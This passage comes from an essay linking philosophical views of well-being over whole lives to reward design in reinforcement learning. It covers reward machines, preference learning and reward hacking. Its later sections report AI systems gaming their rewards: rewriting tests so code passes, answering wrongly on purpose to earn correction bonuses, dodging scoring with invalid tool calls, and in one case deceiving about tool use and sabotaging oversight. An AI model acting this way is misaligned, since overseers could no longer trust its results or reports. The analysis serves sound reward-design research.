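Rewarding redemption requires a record of events as well as scores. A machine for the café owner could have four stages: no failure, failure, lesson learned and redeemed. If she succeeds by using the lesson, the machine moves to "redeemed" and adds the extra 5 to the reward. An inheritance doesn't change the stage, even if it makes her just as well off.

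Now suppose she has also failed as a songwriter. Her second café doesn't redeem that, so the machine has to store each failure separately and link it to the right later events. If it tracks ten independent failures and records only whether each is open or closed, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. If it records all four stages for each, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576. A count from 0 to 10 would be enough if the failures were interchangeable, but a count can't show which failure a new success might redeem.

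A computer can easily store ten yes-or-no entries, but learning to act on them is hard. The entries have 1,024 possible combinations, and the agent has to learn what to do for each combination in every state of the environment. A neural network may generalise from combinations it has seen to ones it hasn't, but it may get some of those wrong.

No finite automaton can keep track of an unlimited number of open items. Suppose a machine has 100 states and someone makes anywhere from 0 to 100 promises. That gives 101 possible numbers, so at least two, say 40 and 70, must leave the machine in the same state. If the person then keeps 40 promises, she has none left in one case and 30 left in the other, but the machine ends in the same state both times. For a similar reason, Toro Icarte and colleagues note that a reward machine can't count how many times an agent has visited a state.

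We can avoid this by limiting the number of promises or the length of the history, though the machine may then be enormous. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead adds a stack to the machine, which is a memory of unlimited size where only the latest item is accessible. A stack suits tasks nested inside other tasks, but it is less suitable for redemption because people don't redeem their failures in reverse order.

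### Rare rewards and unreliable records

The café machine might give no reward for years, and an agent that has never seen a redemption has little to learn from. Toro Icarte and colleagues have their agent use the machine's structure to work out, after each step, what would also have happened if the machine had been in each of its other states. If the agent reaches the office without coffee, for example, it gets no reward, but it can still learn the route for when it has some.

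They also use reward shaping, which adds rewards for progress without changing which policies are best. The added reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns a number to each state. Suppose there is no discounting (γ = 1), and Φ is 0.5 while the agent has coffee and 0 otherwise. The agent then receives 0.5 for picking up the coffee and 0.5 for delivering it, instead of 1 at the end. If it breaks a decoration on the way, it loses the first 0.5.

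Another of their methods trains a separate policy for each change of stage, which can be fast but shortsighted. The policy for getting coffee goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if a more distant one would make the whole trip shorter. This is a serious drawback when the value depends on how the stages fit together.

Memory also makes detection errors more damaging. If a calendar program misreads one week's mood, it miscalculates only that week's reward. But if it misses Carmen's message releasing Ana, it treats the promise as open until Saturday and then penalises Ana for breaking it. If the program classifies each event correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, its record has about a 60% chance of containing no mistakes after ten events. Researchers have begun to work on this problem, for instance in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024).

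### Goals without a deadline

Suppose Ana borrows money and promises to repay it eventually. A slow plan is certain to work but takes 30 months. A gamble has an even chance of working after one month, but if it fails she will never repay. With a reward of 1 for repayment and a monthly discount factor of 0.9, the slow plan is worth about 0.04 and the gamble 0.45, so an agent maximizing discounted reward gambles.

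A discount factor closer to 1 would fix this case but not the general problem. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no discounted reward can always express "eventually reach the goal" if the designer must choose the reward without knowing the environment's probabilities. Letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help, because the problem is discounting. This result helps explain why Subramani and colleagues found that temporal logic can express some goals that reward machines can't.

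Alur and colleagues show that a reward machine can express this goal if the agent maximises its long-run average reward instead. The machine gives a reward of 1 at every step after the loan is repaid, so the expected average equals the probability of repayment. The drawback is that repaying in thirty years is as good as repaying next month.

An agent may be unable to learn a goal reliably even when we can state it exactly. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) study goals written in linear temporal logic, which describes infinite histories with operators such as "always" and "eventually". They prove that no algorithm can guarantee, with high probability, a nearly optimal policy in every environment after a limited amount of practice, unless some fixed number of steps is always enough to settle whether the agent has met the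 goal.

We can illustrate their argument with two levers. Each time the agent pulls one of them, there is a probability p that a door opens. Each time it pulls the other, there is a probability p that the door locks for good. Otherwise nothing happens. The agent wants to open the door eventually, and it can restart as often as it likes while practising. But until it has seen the door open or lock, it can only guess which lever is which. To keep the chance of choosing a bad policy below δ, where δ is less than one half, the number of practice steps N must satisfy

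N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

If δ is 0.1 and p is 0.01, the agent needs at least 161 steps. If p is 0.0001, it needs about 16,000. Since p could be smaller still, no fixed amount of practice is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues tested several published algorithms on a similar problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the practice they needed rose steeply as p fell.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the agent has only 100 pulls and p is one in a million, using all of them on the right lever gives only about a 0.01% chance of opening the door, so choosing the wrong lever barely lowers the agent's chance of success. A designer who knows a lower limit on p can also get a guarantee without a deadline.

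Alur and colleagues prove a similar result for goals of staying safe forever, such as never breaking a promise. An action that is safe 99.99% of the time will probably go well in 100 trials, so the agent can't distinguish it from one that is always safe. But if the agent repeats the action 100,000 times, the chance of avoiding disaster is less than 0.01%.

These theorems rule out guarantees that cover every possible environment, but agents may still learn such goals well in practice. The theorems also matter less for many of the values people hold about histories, because those histories are finite. Ana's promise to Carmen falls due on Saturday, and a person's life ends. For a goal with a known time limit, Yang and colleagues get their guarantee by adding memory to the state and using an ordinary reward.

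### When memory makes an objective empty

If the state contains the full history, every reward is Markov. This makes the claim that an agent maximises a reward much less informative than it sounds. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah made this point about coherence arguments, which hold that an agent with consistent preferences will maximise expected utility. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that any observed behaviour is compatible with maximising expected utility, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks its actual history highest.

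Suppose a robot twitches at random for an hour. If a function assigns 1 to that exact sequence of twitches and 0 to every other history, the robot has maximised it, but we have learned nothing about what the robot will do next. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees with Shah about what coherence arguments imply for advanced AI. But whether AI systems will tend to pursue goals is a separate question from whether an unrestricted function of histories rules out any behaviour.

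An objective is more informative when we choose it in advance and limit its memory. If one event either happens or doesn't at each of 20 steps, there are 1,048,576 possible histories, and 2^1,048,576 ways to give each of them a value of 0 or 1. A machine with two states that gives a reward of 0 or 1 at each step can have at most 256 sets of rules. A machine that rewarded only one exact sequence of 1,000 twitches would need at least 1,000 states to track its position in the sequence.

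A limited memory also makes the objective testable. If two histories leave the environment and the machine in the same states, the objective ranks the agent's options identically from then on. Suppose the machine records only a promise's stage, but an assistant keeps promises to senior colleagues and drops those to junior ones when everything else is the same. Then the machine can't be a full account of what the assistant is pursuing.

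Deciding what to remember means taking a side in the philosophical dispute. An additive theorist who already has each week's well-being score needs no memory, and someone who cares about the shape of a life may need only the highest level so far. Velleman's view requires a record of which later events grew out of which earlier ones, and no record of scores can show that. A small memory isn't necessarily a good one, and the choice of what to remember needs its own justification, much as Broome thinks dispersion does.

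The labels have to be limited too. If "her life has gone well so far" counts as an event, a machine with one state can reward it, because the label already contains the whole judgment. Toro Icarte and colleagues prevent this by making labels depend only on the latest step. But if a language model reads someone's whole history to label whether she has redeemed a failure, the label could depend on anything in that history, so limiting the machine to four stages would do little to limit the objective.

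In some recent methods, the agent learns what to remember. Kar, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to summarise its history and choose its actions together. Their example is a chatbot, which can't interpret a user's "yes" without knowing what came before. The chatbot updates a short summary after each message and bases its reply on the summary alone. Earlier methods often trained the summary to predict what the agent would observe next, whereas Kar and colleagues train it to increase the total reward. Across five tasks, their method did better overall than two prediction-based methods.

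If the summary could hold the whole history, the agent could imitate any policy, so here too the restriction comes from keeping the summary short. But the agent uses this summary to choose actions, and the method assumes that a reward that depends on the history already exists. If that reward ignores broken promises, training gives the agent no reason to remember them for their own sake.

Designers can also get a reward machine without drawing it by hand. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that programs can translate specifications in other formal languages into reward machines or learn the machines from data. A language model could draft one from a written description of a promise. People can read the result, which is its advantage over a learned summary. In the table for Ana's promise, a reviewer could see at once if the draft let her boss release her, and correct that line before training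 began.

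## Learning values about whole histories from human judgments

Someone who couldn't draw a reward machine may still be able to say which of two histories is better. Researchers use such judgments to train agents. A person repeatedly chooses between two trajectories, often shown as short video clips. A program then fits a reward function that would explain the choices, and the agent learns to maximise it. A rater's choices can show that she cares about order, but the fitted reward function won't capture this if the program's model of how people choose can't represent order.

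### Assuming that people add

The usual model, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, assumes that people compare sums of rewards:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(G_B − G_A))

Here G is the sum of the rewards along each trajectory. The model gives A a 50% chance of being chosen if the sums are equal, 73% if A's sum is higher by 1, and 88% if it is higher by 2. The program adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made as probable as possible. According to *SP3O* (2026), most work in the field still assumes that people judge by the undiscounted sum. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) collects raters' reasons as well as their choices, but still starts from a discounted sum.

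Suppose a rater always prefers the rising five-week history to the falling one. If the reward for a week depends only on its score, both histories contain the same five rewards. The model will predict a 50% chance however often she picks the rising one. With a discount factor below 1, the difference between the two sums is

G_rising − G_falling = (1 − γ⁴)(r(1) − r(5)) + (γ − γ³)(r(2) − r(4))

where r(1) is the reward for a week that scores 1. The two factors containing γ are positive, so the program can explain her choices only by rewarding a 1 more than a 5, or a 2 more than a 4. Other comparisons would pull the rewards back the right way, but her liking for improvement would still count as evidence that she likes bad weeks.

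If the state includes the week number, the program can instead learn to reward later weeks more. This reward fits her choices but may misrepresent her values. With weights of 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4, an agent would take 2 points of well-being from her first week to add 1 to her last.

The person who dislikes ending below her best causes a different error. Suppose she scores four three-week histories made of low (L), medium (M) and high (H) weeks. The program then fits one reward per level by minimising the squared differences between each history's total reward and her score for it.

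| History | Her value | Fitted sum |
|---|---|---|
| HML | 4 | 5.25 |
| LMH | 6 | 5.25 |
| HMH | 8 | 7.75 |
| LML | 3 | 2.75 |

The program can't distinguish HML from LMH. It also estimates that a high week is worth 2.5 more than a low one, although she puts the difference at 2. She marked LML down for ending below its best week, and the program attributes the lower rating to low weeks in general.

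### Judging where a clip leads

In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) criticise the summed-reward model for ignoring what happens after a clip ends. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In another clip, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's summed reward, while the crash falls outside the first clip, so the model predicts that people will prefer the first.

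They propose that people judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best possible decisions. When actions have certain results,

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the best total the agent could still get from a given state. The model then uses the same formula for choice probabilities, with the difference in regret in place of the difference in sums.

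To test this, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a game in which a van crosses a 10 × 10 grid. Workers were told that reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and ordinary moves cost small amounts. Excluding people who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. On choices not used for fitting, the regret model had an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses mean that the person's actual choice was typically given a probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%, respectively, so the improvement was real but small. Rewards fitted with the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often when there were few comparisons, but both models did well when there were many.

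Regret also solves a practical problem with the summed-reward model. Under that model, adding the same amount to every step's reward never changes a comparison between equally long clips, but it can change what the agent should do. An agent that gets a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal will hurry. If the fitted rewards are all 2 higher, it gets +1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

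But the regret model is still additive, because Knox and colleagues define a clip's regret as a sum over its steps, and each step's contribution depends only on the state and the action. When results are certain, the regret model ranks complete histories with the same starting point exactly as the summed-reward model does. So if the five weeks are the complete history, the rising and falling histories have equal regret.

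If the five weeks are a clip from something longer, the regret model can rank the rising version higher because it ends in a better state. This resembles Hersch and Weltman's suggestion that a rising life appeals to us partly because it has more good still to come. Some apparent preferences about shape may therefore be predictions about what happens next, and raters who see only clips are especially likely to make them.

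Those predictions may be wrong. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a robot moves left, away from a treasure, and the rater approves because she wrongly thinks the grid wraps around. A program that uses regret and has the real layout will infer that she values the left edge for itself. Marklund and Van Roy instead add the rater's own estimate of future reward to the sum of the clip's rewards, and fit both from her choices. They prove that this recovers her goals even if her beliefs are false. The proof assumes that a Markov reward can express her preferences between whole histories, so it does not cover someone who cares about the order of events.

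Researchers could also change how raters judge. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to get people to judge in the way the program assumes. This should make the fit more accurate, but once a rater has learned to add up rewards, her judgments will no longer reveal anything else she cared about.

### Fitting a memory as well as a reward

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, let the program learn a memory state of its own:

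G = R(s₁, a₁, h₁) + R(s₂, a₂, h₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T, h_T)

where h is a hidden state that the model updates after every step. The model sees only a number for each complete trajectory and has to work out what to remember. In one of their five tasks, treasure is worthless unless the agent has already collected a key, but the visible state records only the agent's position. The hidden state has to do the job that "promise outstanding" did for the borrowed bicycle.

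On the key task, a model without memory had a mean squared error of 7.76 in predicting a trajectory's value, while the best all-round model with memory had an error of 0.39. When plotted, the latter's hidden states from before and after collecting the key formed separate groups. Agents trained on the learned rewards, with access to the hidden state, performed nearly as well as agents given the true rewards and memory, and outperformed them on two tasks.

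A program, not a person, labelled these trajectories using known rules. The experiment therefore shows that a model can recover a memory-dependent value from labels that reflect it, but not that people's labels reflect such values. Early and colleagues did test robustness by swapping labels at random. On almost every measure, they had to swap at least 30% of the labels before the best model performed as badly as the memoryless model with perfect labels.

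Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used comparisons made by people, though the people were the researchers themselves. Their model scores a clip as

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_Tr_T

Each reward r can depend on everything up to that step, and each weight w can depend on the entire clip, including later steps. This is close to Liu's account of redemption, in which a later success reduces the weight of an earlier misfortune.

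The benefit depended on the task. On four mazes, agents averaged 49.4 with this model, 24.3 with a version of Early and colleagues' model and 20.2 with a memoryless reward. The benchmark's own reward gave 58.8. On robot-arm tasks, the three learned rewards were much closer, at 74.7, 68.7 and 72.8 in the same order. A simulated robot also learned to do double backflips with this model, from 300 comparisons. A memoryless reward failed at this, as expected, because the reward has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned.

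However, Kim, Park and colleagues train the agent on the rewards without the weights, which depend on steps the agent hasn't taken yet. Their standard agent also chooses its actions from the current state alone. The weights, the part of the model most suited to representing redemption, therefore help explain the rater's choices but aren't used to train the agent.

### Judging a complete answer

Language models are the best-known application of learning from comparisons. Knox and colleagues point out that in the main examples, each clip is a single step, consisting of one complete answer. The rater therefore already judges a short whole. She can give credit to an answer that corrects an early mistake, and the model doesn't require her to score each sentence and add up the scores. Additivity becomes a restriction only when a program scores several answers separately and sums the results. Even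 then, the state can be the full text of the conversation, so the reward for the tenth answer can depend on a promise made in the second.

Recent work has applied regret to the steps inside an answer. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge unfinished reasoning by imagining how it will continue. They write the regret of a step o as

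regret(o) = −α [log(π*(o) / π_ref(o)) − D]

Here π* is the best policy, π_ref is the original model and α controls how close training keeps the policy to that model. D measures how far the model that wrote the answer would later depart from the best policy. Without D, this would be the score used in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward.

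The researchers trained small Qwen3 models on about 16,000 comparisons of AI-written answers. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo picks the better answer, the 4-billion-parameter model trained with their method had a length-corrected win rate of 55.1%, compared with 32.9% for DPO. On another test, Arena-Hard, the rival method KTO scored 63.9% and theirs scored 60.1%.

In another experiment, more directly about whole histories, Kim, Cho and colleagues cut the last 16 to 80 tokens (short pieces of text) from correct solutions to maths problems, and added comparisons that ranked the complete solution above the cut one. This raised the accuracy of a DPO-trained model on school maths from 72.6% to 77.7%. Their own method stayed at about 80% with or without the extra comparisons, which suggests that it already treats unfinished solutions as worse.

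None of this shows that human raters think in terms of regret, since the training data was either synthetic or based on whether answers were correct. The regret of an answer is also still the sum of the regrets of its steps.

### Which step earned the credit

A judgment of a whole history doesn't show how much each part contributed. Suppose a user gives four stars to a conversation with ten replies. The third reply may have solved her problem, or the last may have made up for poor earlier ones. An agent can learn from overall ratings alone, but it needs many rated conversations to tell which replies affected the ratings.

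Return redistribution is meant to speed this up by dividing the total into rewards for single steps. Some methods assume an even split. Others, including one that Jose Arjona-Medina and colleagues published in 2019, train a network to predict the total from the sequence of events. Early and colleagues tried rewarding each step by the change it makes to the predicted total, which gives telescoping credits like those in the café example. These credits penalise the owner's failure and reward her second café, whereas an even split would reward both equally.

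Neither division shows where the value really belongs, which is Broome's objection to arbitrary dispersion. An engineer can accept an arbitrary division if it makes the agent learn faster, but a bad division can mislead an agent that hasn't finished learning.

A model that accurately predicts the total reward of a trajectory doesn't necessarily divide it well among the steps. On the key task, the model that Early and colleagues found most accurate on complete trajectories, with an error of 0.36, calculated each step's reward from the change in its prediction. Its error on single steps was 0.010, barely better than the 0.011 of the model with no memory. The second most accurate model on complete trajectories was about ten times more accurate on single steps, because it had learned step rewards directly.

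Redistribution also requires a memory of earlier events. Without a record of Ana's promise, the program can't distinguish a kept promise from a favour, so it will score her help on Saturday at an average of what the two are worth.

Another way to assign credit is to make an assumption about where errors usually lie. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a hand-written reward and corrects it using comparisons between whole trajectories. When a rater disagrees with the reward, the program could raise the score of the trajectory she preferred or lower the score of the other. It favours lowering at first, because hand-written rewards often give too much credit to something undesirable. A designer who forgot to reward redemption has made the opposite mistake, and the program would tend to correct it by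 lowering the score for the inheritance instead of adding credit for the lesson.

Asking people about single steps gives more detailed information but can miss their preferences about the order of the steps. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) compares a robot's plan with a person's correction at 30 matching points, because a single comparison of the whole can hide local differences. This makes sense if the person objected to a particular movement. But if she replaced a history that starts at 5 and falls with one that starts at 1 and rises, a week-by-week comparison would record that she preferred a 1 to a 5 in the first week.

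### Learning the rater's biases

A model that can learn that endings matter will learn it equally well from a rater who values good endings and from one who simply remembers endings best. The weighted sum in the Preference Transformer could come close to the peak-end rule by putting half the weight on the most intense moment and half on the last. If such a model were trained on the choices of the students in the cold-water experiment, it would score a trial higher when milder pain was added to it.

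Early and colleagues discuss a holiday planner that learns from customers' star ratings and concentrates its budget on a few key moments. They leave open whether it should do this, but argue that in either case the model of the rater must include her biases. This is sensible, because a model that omits them will treat them as features of a good holiday. But removing a bias later requires knowing which part of the fitted model is the bias, and her choices alone aren't enough to identify it. *RLAF* (2025) avoids the problem by having an automaton make the comparisons, which eliminates errors of memory but requires someone to specify the objective first.

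Ratings of conversations with AI show some of the patterns that the peak-end rule predicts. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) used crowdworkers' ratings of each turn to predict their final rating of the conversation, and found that later turns generally counted for more. Because the analysis included every turn, this is fairly direct evidence that raters give the end extra weight. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) similarly found that a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than earlier turns did. But these systems are meant to make successful suggestions, so a user who gives one extra weight may be judging correctly.

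A conversation's worst moment may also affect how people rate the whole. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office workers rated the empathy of every reply in 695 conversations, then rated each conversation overall. Conversations with at least one poor reply scored about 0.66 points lower on a five-point scale, after adjusting for the model, the user and the topic. That is a large effect, but we can't tell whether people gave the worst reply disproportionate weight, because a poor reply also lowers the average and some of these conversations had several.

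The closest evidence about shape comes from *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025), a study of about 2,100 conversations. They turned each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how the conversation moved from one message to the next. A model given only these measurements and the timing of messages was right 68% of the time about which conversation a user had rated higher. A language model that read the whole transcript was right 70% of the time, and combining the two raised accuracy to 80%. Satisfaction was highest when a poor start led into a stable conversation, and lowest when a good start led into an erratic one.

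Gooding and Grefenstette conclude that users reward recovery from an early error. That fits Velleman's preference for the rising life, but they didn't measure how satisfied users were at each moment. They called a start "poor" when the first reply was far in meaning from the user's first message, and a conversation "erratic" when consecutive messages differed a lot on average. A user who changes the subject because she is enjoying herself would also make a conversation more erratic by this measure.

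A developer who trains an assistant on ratings like these could check them for bias with the side-by-side test that would suit the cold-water trials. Raters would compare a conversation that solves the user's problem and stops with one that solves it but then adds a pleasant exchange that wastes her time. If raters prefer the shorter conversation, but users who had the longer one give it more stars, the extra stars are a poor reason to train the assistant to keep talking.

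## What happens when an agent maximises a shape

A biographer who judges that a life was better because it improved over time can't change how that life went. But an agent trained to maximise a score for such lives can affect everything the score depends on, including how bad the early years are. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward without doing what the designer meant to encourage, and most simple scores for shape can be hacked.

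### Lowering the start and cutting off the end

Suppose a calendar program maximises the sum of a person's weekly scores plus a bonus of k times the rise from the first score to the last. Lowering the first week's score by 1 reduces the sum by 1 but raises the bonus by k, so it increases the overall value whenever k is greater than 1. If k is 1.5, the history 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 has an overall value of 21, and the history 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 has an overall value of 21.5.

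Keeping k below 1, as Glasgow's view suggests, rules out pure sabotage but still allows bad trades. A point in the first week counts for 1 − k and a point in the last week counts for 1 + k. With k at 0.5, the program would take almost 3 points from the first week to add 1 to the last.

Suppose the program serves the person who dislikes ending below her best. Her latest week was a 5, her best so far, and the next would be a 2, which is still a good week. Adding it raises the total by 2 but opens a gap of 3 between her best week and her last, so the value of the history falls by 1. A program that could end the history at its peak would therefore do so. That might mean closing a project or cancelling the rest of a holiday, but if the history is her life, it means her death. People who show the James Dean effect make a similar comparison, but they are only rating lives.

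The program would continue if it expected two more weeks at 2, because they add 4 and the gap is still 3. But it gains little by making her best weeks better. The histories 3, 4, 3 and 3, 5, 3 are both worth 9, because raising the middle week from 4 to 5 adds 1 to both the total and the gap. If the gap counted double, the program would do best to hold the middle week down to 3.

A bonus for improvement can also give an agent a reason to stop early. If k is the weight of the bonus, adding a week at level w after a week at level L changes the value by w + k(w − L). Adding a week at 2 after a week at 5 therefore lowers the value by 1 when k is 1, but raises it by 1.7 when k is 0.1. Fletcher's proposal to give the end of a life extra weight removes the incentive to spoil the start, but it can still reward stopping early, because the same formula applies with k as the extra weight. If every week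 scores between 1 and 5, another week always adds value as long as k is below a quarter. If scores can be arbitrarily close to zero, no positive k guarantees this.

Agents already respond to incentives to finish early. *ProCredit* (2026) describes discounting as penalising length, because each extra turn delays the reward for success. With a discount factor of 0.9, one more turn reduces the value of that reward by a tenth. Agents trained with discounting used fewer turns and lost accuracy, mainly on medium and hard tasks.

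### Trivial promises and avoided commitments

A program that earns a point for every promise it keeps can earn a hundred points by promising and sending a hundred reminders that nobody needs. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found that models similarly exploit rewards for long reasoning when given enough computing power, and that a penalty for repetition helps. But the program could avoid such a penalty by making each trivial promise different.

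The reward machine for Ana's promise avoids this by giving no reward for a kept promise and subtracting 10 for a broken one. But if 5% of her promises fail without a good excuse, each promise lowers her reward by 0.5 on average, so she gets the most reward by making none.

Something similar happened to Composer, a coding model that the company Cursor trains on its users' reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) reported that the model had learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it didn't write. Editing rates would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward. Composer had also learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid calls, so the model could avoid being scored on its likely failures.

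A better design for promises also counts what a promise does for the person who receives it, so a promise that does nothing for them earns nothing. If being able to rely on Ana is worth 2 to Carmen, a 5% risk of losing 10 is worth taking, but not a 25% risk.

### Staged failures

Suppose a program gets a reward of 5 whenever someone redeems a failure. It wouldn't cause the first café's failure, which has a reward of −10, but it would gain 4 by arranging a failure with a reward of −1 and then helping her redeem it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues mention a racing agent with a similar fault, which loops through checkpoints to collect points and never finishes the race.

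*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) deals with this problem in language models. Abbasloo and Cheng train a model to answer a question, argue against its answer, and then judge the argument and give a final answer. The reward covers the whole exchange and gives credit for correcting a wrong first answer, so a model might get the first answer wrong on purpose. They say they have seen this happen in their own code, but they don't say how often.

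For comparison, they also trained models with SCoRe, a method that Kumar and colleagues published in 2024. Its main training stage gives a reward of 1 for each correct answer, plus 10 times the difference between the second score and the first. This is the improvement formula with k = 10.

| First answer | Second answer | Sum | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 10 | 11 |
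| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that could answer correctly both times would earn more reward on average by giving a wrong first answer, as long as it had more than an 18% chance of correcting it. SCoRe counters this by penalising departures from the original model's behaviour, most strongly for first answers early in training.

The penalty seems to have been enough. With SCoRe, first-answer accuracy rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for the model Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B. Other training methods brought Gemma to about 37%, so the bonus may have held its first answers back, but the results also varied a lot between training runs.

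Abbasloo and Cheng's own reward is safer. It gives 1 point for a correct first answer, 1 for a correct final answer and 0.4 for judging the objection correctly. A correct final answer counts double if the first answer and the objection were both wrong. A model that is right throughout gets 2.4 points, as does one that makes the best possible recovery from a wrong start. A model therefore can't gain by making a deliberate mistake, provided it judges objections equally well whether its first answer was right or wrong.

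### Whether the philosophical views share these incentives

Views that value the pattern of levels over a history can give an agent a reason to stop early, whether they hold that improvement is good in itself or that endings count extra.

Velleman accepts something close to this. In *Well-Being and Time*, he compares deciding when to die with deciding how to end a story. A patient may reasonably be willing to die even though she expects a few more good weeks, or unwilling to die even though she expects only hardship. But he doesn't think that any formula for weekly scores could settle her choice, or that her interest in a good life automatically overrides her interests at each moment. The week at level 2 is good for her when it comes, even if it gives her life a worse ending. If a patient can reasonably accept death, it doesn't follow that anyone else has a reason to bring it about.

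The relational view gives less support to staged hardship. On Liu's account, redemption only reduces the weight of a failure, at best to 0, which is no better than never having failed. Kauppinen's formula gives a similar result. The first pianist's injury subtracts 12, and making up the lost ground adds 12 if she deserves the recovery equally.

Portmore's view looks more vulnerable because it makes redemption good in itself. But it covers only sacrifices that the person chose, so hardship that an agent secretly imposed on her wouldn't count. An agent could still steer her towards goals that require sacrifices, and it would have reason to do so if redeeming the sacrifices added more value than making them took away.

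Some hardship is worth arranging for what it teaches, as when a coach sets difficult exercises, but if an easier exercise would teach the athlete as much, the coach should use it. Staged hardship may have no redeeming value if the agent also stages the recovery. Suppose a program causes the first café to fail and then secretly sends customers to the second. The owner's well-being rises just as it would have if she had used what she learned, but the success isn't hers. A reward machine that detects only a failure, a lesson and a success would still give the bonus.

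### Rewarding only the final result

A designer could drop the bonuses and reward only the result of the whole history. The agent would then get no reward for staged steps, but it could still reach the result in ways nobody intended.

In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models earned a reward of 0.5 if their code compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. They had permission to edit the tests, though nobody told them to. At first they tried rewriting the tests, but mostly wrote new ones that their own code failed. They then tried to solve the problems honestly. When that didn't earn enough reward, they went back to rewriting the tests and succeeded, starting at about the 25th training step.

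This also happens in set-ups where no permission was deliberately left open. Cursor trains its agent on programs that have had a feature removed, and rewards it for rebuilding the feature so that the tests pass. According to Cursor's *Composer 2.5*, creating such tasks at scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on programming tests. As training went on, the model also became more likely to deceive people about its tool use and to sabotage oversight, while a comparison model became less likely to do either.

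These cases are a particular problem for values that depend on relations between events. An agent can get the same final score by solving the problem or by rewriting the test, just as a person can reach the same level of well-being through the second café or through the inheritance.

Another option is to keep the bonuses but make them conditional. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a model earned separate bonuses for good behaviour, and by step 1,302 its reward was still rising while its accuracy fell. The paper proposes giving the bonuses only when the answer is correct. A redemption bonus could similarly depend on a genuine later success. The program could then no longer earn it by faking a recovery, but it could still earn it by failing on purpose and then genuinely succeeding.

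### Limiting what shape can justify

A stricter rule would forbid an agent from making anyone worse off at any time to improve a history's shape. Velleman's claim that a person has separate interests at each moment gives this rule some support. The rule would stop the program from lowering the first week's score. If a week that never happens counts as 0, it would also stop the program from ending a history before a good week.

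But under this rule, shape could decide between two histories of equal length only if their scores matched in every week, as with the café and the inheritance. If the scores differ and one history is at least as good in every week, it already has the higher total. Otherwise, each history is worse than the other in some week, and the rule forbids choosing either for its shape. A relational theorist might welcome this, but a walker who wants the rain at the start of her holiday would need an exception for her own requests.

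A designer could also replace the bonus for a rise with a constraint, such as requiring the last week to score at least 3. The program would gain nothing by lowering the first week once it met this requirement. However, it would have to choose 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 over 5, 5, 5, 5, 2, giving up 7 points of well-being to raise the last week by 1. A ban on breaking promises has the same weakness as a penalty, because the surest way to comply is to make no promises. The designer would need to reward the program separately for being useful.

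For redemption, the designer could reward only responses to misfortunes the program didn't cause, but the program would still have a reason to let misfortunes happen. Suppose it sees the café owner about to make a mistake that would lose her 1. It could prevent the mistake by warning her, but it may earn 5 later if it stays silent. Excluding misfortunes the program could have prevented would remove this incentive, but only if the designer knew what the program could have done.

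A simpler option is to cap the credit for redeeming a failure at the reward lost through that failure. The program then never gains from the credit by causing or allowing a failure. The café owner's credit of 5 is within her limit of 10. If the program discounts later rewards, staging a failure makes it strictly worse off, because the loss comes before the credit. The cap will seem too strict to anyone who thinks that triumph over adversity can make a life better than one without the adversity, as Cullity suggests it did for Mandela. But an agent that acted on that belief would have a reason to create adversity.

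### Preferences only between histories of the same length

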